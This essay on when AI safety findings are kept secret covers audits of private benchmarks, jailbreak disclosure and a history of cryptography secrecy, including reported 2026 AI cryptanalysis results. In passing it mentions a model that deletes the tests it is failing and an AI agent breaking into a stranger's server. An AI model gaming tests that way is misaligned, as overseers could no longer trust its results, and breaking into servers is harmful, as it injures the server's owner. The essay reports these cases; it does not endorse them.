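Keeping a test's questions secret also hides their flaws. In February OpenAI advised everyone to switch to the coding test SWE-bench Pro, but it withdrew the advice on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the test's public tasks were broken. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, one participant described auditing the whole set and finding 15% to 24% of the problems unsolvable. The participant had reported this to the test's makers and received no reply. An outsider could do this audit only because the questions were public.

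An auditor with access to the questions could do much the same for a private test. OpenAI's two reviews suggest most of a workable procedure:

1. Before using the test, the developer publishes a hash of it, a short code that a computer calculates from the file. Altering one question would change the code, so the developer can't quietly swap in easier questions later.
2. The auditor receives the file under an NDA that covers the questions but not the auditor's conclusions.
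3. The auditor picks questions at random and asks several specialists to judge each one independently. For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI had five engineers examine each suspect task. They identified 249 broken tasks out of 731, while a review by AI agents under human supervision identified 200.
4. The auditor reads some of the model's answers to check the grading, and questions the model for signs that it has seen the test.
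5. Specialists write new questions of the same type and difficulty. If the model does much better on the old ones, it has probably learned them.
6. The auditor publishes the share of faulty questions and a corrected score.

The auditor doesn't need to show specialists the whole test, which limits what can leak. If 30% of the questions were faulty, a random sample of 50 would contain about 15 of them. The auditor could then estimate the true share at between roughly 17% and 43%, which is imprecise but enough to show that the test is unreliable. The sample has to be random. OpenAI's first review covered only problems that its model often failed, so the figure of 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, and OpenAI could not have identified questions that were too easy to pass.

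### Safety research that makes models more capable

Bostrom approved of openness about safety, except for techniques that reveal too much about how to build powerful systems. For example, researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI systems do what people want, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell.

Publishing such a method may help rivals build stronger models sooner, with less time to make them safe. This harm is much harder to predict than the harm from a jailbreak, as MIRI's two examples from mathematics illustrate. Secrecy may not delay the harm for long, since more than five groups replicated GPT-2 within about six months without its training code or data. In a close race, a few months might give a careful developer the time it needs to pause, but every other developer's models would go without the safety improvement during those months.

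A company can often disclose a safety finding without the technical details that would help its rivals build better models. For example, it can explain how its filter recognises requests for help with weapons without revealing how it trained the model behind the filter. When the two can't be separated, the company could show the method to government testers or academics who don't build competing models. Sharing it only with rivals would defeat the purpose, because the company is trying not to speed up their progress.

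### What developers can publish in the meantime

Almost every secret of this type sits inside a larger finding that a company can safely describe:

| Keep secret | Publish now | Publish later |
|---|---|---|
| Details that help build weapons | That the model can help, how much it helped people in a trial, and what the company has done about it | Nothing more |
| How an unfixed jailbreak works | That it exists, how severe it is and when the company heard of it | The date of the repair, how well it works and, in most cases, the method |
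| The questions in a test | The subjects, number of questions, scoring rules, a few examples and the auditor's results | The questions, when the test is retired |
| A safety method that makes models more capable | Evidence that it works, and who has checked it | The method, unless a review on a set date finds that it is still dangerous |

A company could disclose a jailbreak without revealing the prompt. Its first notice might read, "On 3 March a researcher reported a universal jailbreak that succeeded in 40 of 50 attempts. We rate its severity as high and are working on a repair." Customers could use this notice to decide whether to add their own filter. A month later the company could add that the same method had failed in 3,000 attempts, which researchers could use to compare companies.

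Announcing a weakness without giving details still carries some risk, because people learn that there is something to find. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted that risk in December 2026 when they announced weaknesses in Internet cryptography without naming the algorithms. The risk is small for jailbreaks, since both companies already advertise rewards for finding them.

### Objections to keeping these secrets

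Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that insiders defend national security secrecy because access to secrets brings them status and power. A company can also benefit from secrecy, by hiding an embarrassing failure or by hinting that its work is too powerful to show. OpenAI's critics suspected it of the latter in 2019. Publishing the existence and severity of every finding makes failures harder to hide, and letting someone independent confirm the danger makes it harder to exaggerate. A specialist can confirm the danger of weapon details and unfixed jailbreaks by judging whether they work. Independent confirmation usually isn't possible for safety research that might speed up AI, because an outsider has no good way to tell a dangerous method from a valuable trade secret, and often the company can't tell either. The company should publish such research unless it can name the capability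 that the method would improve and explain why rivals don't already have it.

Secrecy also prevents other scientists from repeating the work. For a jailbreak, this is a tolerable delay of a few weeks. Weapon details stay secret permanently, so the public has to rely on the few people with access to notice if a company exaggerates or downplays the danger. That is a serious drawback, but publishing the details could lead to deaths.

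The most convincing objection to private tests is that they may be badly made. Three experts reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI helped build, yet dozens of the problems were still faulty. When a company writes its own safety test, keeps the questions secret and reports a good score, the public has little reason beyond the company's word to believe it. The case for secrecy therefore holds only if outsiders audit the test.

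Bostrom thought that perhaps the best argument for uncompromising openness was that if people can excuse themselves from telling the truth whenever it is inconvenient, the habit of telling it weakens. This is a reason to keep the list of exceptions to openness short. Findings about a false tip to the police, or a model that deletes the tests it is failing, don't belong on that list, because an attacker couldn't use them.

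## Who should decide what stays secret?

In most cases so far, the company that made a finding also decided whether to publish it. The company usually understands the finding best, but it also has the most to lose if the finding is embarrassing. A government could decide instead. Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, is a good test of that idea because the US government tried in the 1970s to control what researchers published about it, and began trying again in 2026.

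### Hellman's conference papers

The National Security Agency (NSA) deciphers foreign governments' messages and protects American ones. In 1976 Martin Hellman of Stanford University and his student Whitfield Diffie published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed people on both sides for Stanford's alumni magazine, writes that the NSA accepted that they had used no classified material but still regarded their technique as classified.

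In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the engineering society that had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a conference at Cornell University. He warned that publishing papers on encryption could break arms export laws. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters discovered that he worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that a Senate committee found he had acted on his own initiative.

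Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal. He also told Hellman that if a court found him guilty, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, had planned to present their own papers, but the lawyer advised against it because a long court case would be harder on a student. In October they stood on the stage while Hellman presented their papers for them, and the government took no action.

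Other inventors received formal orders. George Davida of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee had applied for a patent on an encryption device. The Patent Office told him that he could go to prison for two years if he disclosed its principles to anyone except federal agents. It did not say why, how long the order would last, or whether he could appeal. After protests, it withdrew the order in June 1978.

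### Inman's letters and voluntary review

Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman became director of the NSA on the day Meyer wrote his letter. He first sought a law to restrict cryptographic research, but neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted one. In the summer of 1980 he wrote letters to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of America's basic research, about grant proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, who had invented RSA with Adi Shamir. RSA is a cipher that still protects a great deal of Internet traffic. Inman argued that publishing the probable results of the proposed work would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the researchers ask the NSA for money instead.

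Adleman feared that the NSA would classify his work. The NSF funded it anyway, on the condition that he show the foundation any result that might need classifying and wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing it. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to that wording and negotiated different terms for him.

A committee of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's top lawyer then looked for a general solution. It rejected compulsory review, partly because the members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. It proposed a voluntary system:

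1. An author sends a manuscript to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
2. The NSA promptly returns it with any cuts, changes or delays that it wants, and explains them as far as it can.
3. An author who disagrees may appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
4. The author and the journal remain free to ignore the advice.

Davida was the only committee member to dissent. He thought a voluntary system could be the first step towards a compulsory one.

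By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, reaching an agreement with the authors each time. Almost all the papers it read were therefore harmless even by its own standards, although authors who expected trouble may have withheld theirs. The NSA was still dissatisfied, because one "blockbuster" paper could slip through. After about a decade the system "fell apart", in Inman's words, because cryptography had by then found so many uses.

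Open publication prevailed partly because the NSA had no clear legal power to stop it and the work had spread too far to suppress. MIT received 7,000 requests for a report describing RSA, and Hellman pointed out that researchers would "give 100 talks" about a paper before they submitted it. Newspapers sided with the professors. Businesses were also putting valuable information on computers, and the government was not going to supply the codes to protect it.

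Inman later said that the damage to the NSA's eavesdropping was smaller than he had feared, because for years few people outside governments used strong encryption. He also told Corrigan-Gibbs that his priorities had changed, and that if he faced the decision again, he would want to know how quickly the researchers could get good encryption to the people who needed it.

The NSA also influenced cryptography in less visible ways. When IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, which banks came to rely on, the NSA asked for 48-bit keys instead of 64-bit ones, and the two settled on 56. Each bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so losing eight bits made the search 256 times shorter. In 1979, Inman publicly called the accusation of tampering "totally false". Documents declassified decades later showed that his statement was misleading at best.

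### What Anthropic published in 2026

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its Claude Mythos model had found. One was on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message. HAWK was under consideration as a future standard, but nobody had adopted it. *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains that the attack roughly halves HAWK's security in bits, so a forgery meant to take 2¹²⁸ steps would take about 2⁶⁴. Larger keys would make up for this but make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was the main reason to use it. Green was struck that the attack needed no new mathematics, only known tools that nobody had combined in this way.

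The other attack was on a shortened version of AES, the cipher that encrypts most of the world's stored data. This version has fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Nobody depended on HAWK or the shortened AES, so publishing both attacks endangered no users. It also gave the people choosing the next standard a timely warning.

Four months later Anthropic was more cautious. It had found an attack on some lattice-based ciphers, a family that includes leading candidates to replace today's encryption once quantum computers can break it. The attack would need a quantum computer far larger than any that exists. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Confusion, Government Warnings* (2026) describes how researchers discussed the work at a closed meeting at MIT in November, before its release on 30 November. In the meantime, a cryptic post by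 an Anthropic employee fed rumours that the company had broken encryption. The private discussion gave experts time to examine the result, but everyone else had only a worrying hint that they could not check.

### The findings that two companies withheld

On 2 December the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum encryption, the new standards designed to resist quantum computers. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reported that AI companies had privately warned the agency. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the Internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect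 the new standards. They withheld the names of the algorithms, the methods used and the exact dates of the discoveries.

The New York Times soon reported that the problem was in elliptic curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, messages and banking apps (summarised in Tangermann, 2026, *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*). Anthropic had known of the flaw since at least October, and OpenAI replicated it in November. The flaw affected only a weaker version of the method, and no one outside the companies and governments could say how badly.

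By then the NSA had gone beyond asking for discretion about the results. On 3 December The New York Times reported that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause such research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, gives an account of the story). Reuters added details in a report that appeared as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). According to its two unnamed sources, Google had also stopped, and the NSA was considering three further restrictions:

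- People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance to do sensitive work on cryptography.
- AI companies would limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses in ciphers.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (Axios), VandeHei (2026) reported that the talks had been going on since the summer. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei also wrote that the NSA examined unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", but approved of the government's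 approach to encryption.

The NSA disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). In the statement Tangermann quotes, the agency denied "slowing down advances in technology" and described its work with the companies as a joint defence against foreign threats. That isn't quite a denial that it asked for a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how companies do this research and who sees the results.

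### Reasons to withhold the method

A weakness in an algorithm's mathematics can't be patched the way Smallpic's maintainer could repair its flaw, with three lines of code. Every browser, bank and phone that uses the weak algorithm has to switch to another, and two computers can't communicate using the new one until both support it. Some devices will be in service for years before anyone can update or replace them. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own migrations to take several years, and even after speeding them up, they did not plan to finish before 2027.

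Defenders can also act without knowing the method. They need to know that they should switch soon and what to switch to, and the December warnings included both. Google and Mozilla responded by moving up their own plans. Similarly, election officials in 2006 could protect Diebold's voting machines without knowing how to attack them.

The embargo formula gives a rough idea of what secrecy is worth here. Suppose replacing the algorithm everywhere takes three years, and a hostile government would need three months on average to find the weakness itself. Secrecy then protects users from that government for about three months and leaves them exposed for the other 33. Publishing the method would remove those three months of protection, so it would be worthwhile only if it got everybody to switch more than three months sooner. Against a criminal gang with no comparable AI or computers, secrecy might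 protect users for most of the three years.

The formula understates the importance of speed because, according to the NSA, adversaries are already recording encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Switching algorithms will protect only messages sent afterward, so each month of delay leaves more messages for them to read.

### Reasons to doubt the secrecy

Outsiders can't check a finding that nobody will describe. Without the details, a hospital that can afford to replace its scanners or its network equipment this year, but not both, can't judge which is more urgent. Investors also lacked these details, and the price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

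A warning that steers people away from a weak algorithm can also show them where to look for the weakness. The NSA advised anyone who could not yet use the new standards to choose the strongest options from a list it had approved in 2015. By 4 December the blogger Andy Wang had noticed that the list left out the 256-bit elliptic curves found in most browsers and messaging apps, and inferred that they were the weak ones (*Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*). The New York Times pointed to the same curves three days later.

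Wang also suggested that the NSA had known of the weakness since 2015, had used it for spying, and spoke up only because AI models could now find it. This is speculation, and the NSA might have dropped the curves from its list out of ordinary caution. But the agency once weakened a banking standard and denied it, so a denial alone would not settle the question now. Evidence about the weakness and its discovery might settle it, but the companies are withholding that evidence.

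Others may also find the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had found weaknesses "separately", while The New York Times wrote that OpenAI had replicated Anthropic's discovery a month later. If OpenAI already knew that there was something to find, its success is weaker evidence of how quickly an outsider would find it, although outsiders have known that too since 2 December. According to one of Reuters' sources, some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a Chinese laboratory could do in January what Anthropic had done by October.

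Shafi Goldwasser, who won a Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, supports closer coordination with security agencies and accepts that researchers may need to hold back a dangerous discovery while others assess it and prepare defences (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But she argues that slowing the research itself won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, because nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few laboratories. She writes that people trust a cipher because it has survived years of open attack. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is the usual view in her field. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, cryptographers also assume that the enemy will learn how a cipher works.

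The companies quoted Goldwasser's argument in their joint statement, yet both had reportedly paused. A pause makes some sense if spies can read a laboratory's files, since they can't steal work that nobody has done. It would also give the companies time to improve their security. But one of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, at a time when everybody needed to know how bad the weakness was. Better security and a smaller team would reduce the risk of theft without stopping the work.

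Restrictions on customers have a wider effect. On 8 December Anthropic barred all users of Claude from developing new ways to break widely used cryptography. It expected this to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions with its Opus models, but admitted that it might also block the design of new ciphers and some research in number theory. The low percentage is not very reassuring, because very few people do this kind of research and the rule could affect most of them. The cryptographer Paul Grubbs, in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026), argued that such rules would hamper the engineers who have to assess weaknesses and build replacements. He expected large companies to negotiate exceptions that start-ups and independent researchers would not get.

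So the companies had good reason to withhold the method for a limited time. They had less reason to keep the algorithm's name secret after the government's advice gave readers a strong clue, because ordinary users were then probably the people who knew least. The pause is the hardest to defend because it binds only the laboratories that had reported their findings.

### EternalBlue and the government's own secrets

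The NSA had made this kind of decision before. When an American agency finds a vulnerability, a committee from ten departments and agencies, with the NSA as its secretariat, decides whether to tell the vendor or keep the flaw secret for use in spying, police work or military operations. The White House published the rules for this process, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in 2017. The members consider how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and how valuable it is to intelligence. They are supposed to review each undisclosed flaw at least once a year.

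The best-known failure of such secrecy involved EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. The NSA reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft. At the RAND study's headline rediscovery rate of 6% a year, there was about a one in four chance that somebody else would find the flaw in that time. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the NSA's tools, and the agency warned Microsoft, apparently because it expected them to be leaked. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April.

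On 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. English hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments, and some could not use their scanners. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. The following month NotPetya, which used the same exploit, did billions of dollars of damage to companies around the world.

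Many of the victims had not installed a patch that was two months old, so earlier disclosure would not have protected all of them, but it would have given them years instead of weeks to install it. Even a careful agency can also reveal a secret tool by using it. Symantec, a security company, reported in 2019 that hackers linked to China had used a version of related NSA tools a year before the leak, perhaps after capturing them in an NSA attack.

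Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles and called on governments to report flaws instead of stockpiling them. In December 2026, according to Grubbs, Smith proposed that some dangerous AI abilities, including breaking encryption, might be reserved for government institutions and national laboratories. If so, those institutions would be the first to learn of flaws in Microsoft's products, and Microsoft would again have to trust them to report what they found.

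The process is more accountable than it was. Officials reported that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, but not how many it had kept secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it discloses most flaws or only a few. The process also relies on a vendor to patch the flaw, but a weakness in elliptic curves would affect thousands of vendors, and telling them all would be close to telling the public.

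### China's reporting rule

Since September 2021, China has required companies that supply software and network equipment to report any vulnerability in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers generally may not publish the details before there is a patch, and they may send unpublished details abroad only to the product's supplier.

This partly resembles coordinated disclosure, and a central office that is told about every flaw could warn everyone affected. But two days is rarely enough to write a patch, so the ministry collects reports of flaws that attackers can still exploit. In 2023, researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced how the ministry's reports reached the Ministry of State Security, which runs its own hacking operations.

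An engineer at Alibaba's cloud company discovered the Log4Shell flaw and followed the usual custom of telling the software's maintainers privately first. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly told the ministry too.

The "first look" the NSA was considering would give the agency a similar advantage over everyone else. It would apply to far fewer findings, and American companies can object in public and in court. But it has the same basic problem, because an agency that benefits from unrepaired flaws would learn of them before the people who could repair them.

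### Comparing the deciders

An independent coordinator would have less reason to favour secrecy. CERT/CC has done this job for software since 1988, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed clearinghouse would do it for jailbreaks. The table compares this option with the others.

| Who decides | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company that made the finding | Knows the finding best, but not what enemies already know | Sales, reputation and lawsuits | Weak, unless auditors can read its records |
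| The NSA alone | Expert in codes and foreign threats | Breaks codes as well as protecting them | Very weak; the truth about the banking standard took decades to come out |
| The US inter-agency process | Wide, with ten departments and agencies | Mixed, since some members want to use the flaws | Some; it counts the flaws it discloses but not those it keeps |
| China's ministry | Wide, because companies must report | Severe, since state hackers can use the flaws | None to the public |
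| An independent coordinator | Depends on what companies and governments tell it | Smallest, if nobody with a stake controls its money | Good, if it publishes its rules, dates and totals |

The coordinator may not know enough to decide well. It may be unaware that a foreign government is about to find the same flaw, and its staff may not be able to judge an attack on elliptic curves. The 1980 committee had the same problem, because its members had no clearances and so could not tell whether the NSA's fears were justified. CERT/CC also depends on US government money, which makes it less independent than it looks.

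One possible model is the appeal panel from that period. The NSA chose two of its five members, which gave the agency a hearing but not a majority. A modern version could include cryptographers with clearances, a representative of the companies and hospitals that must migrate, and experts from allied countries. Professional societies could choose the members the NSA does not. The President's adviser chose them under the old plan but should not do so now, because the President also directs the NSA. The panel would see the whole finding within days. It would decide what to publish immediately and set a date when the rest would become public unless a majority voted to extend the secrecy and gave its reasons.

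The panel would have the same limits as the NSA's plan. Each new reader could leak the secret, clearances would exclude many of the best cryptographers because they are not American, and the panel could not bind a laboratory in Beijing. But the NSA's plan also leaves the decision to an agency that has misled the public about cryptography before.

Few safety findings need an elaborate decision process. A company can decide how to handle a jailbreak of its own model, as long as someone else sets the deadline for disclosure. A government laboratory that studies dangerous germs can judge better than any AI company whether a model's instructions would help someone make one. When an AI agent breaks into a stranger's server, the owner should hear about it the same day, and neither the company nor the government should be able to delay the notice.
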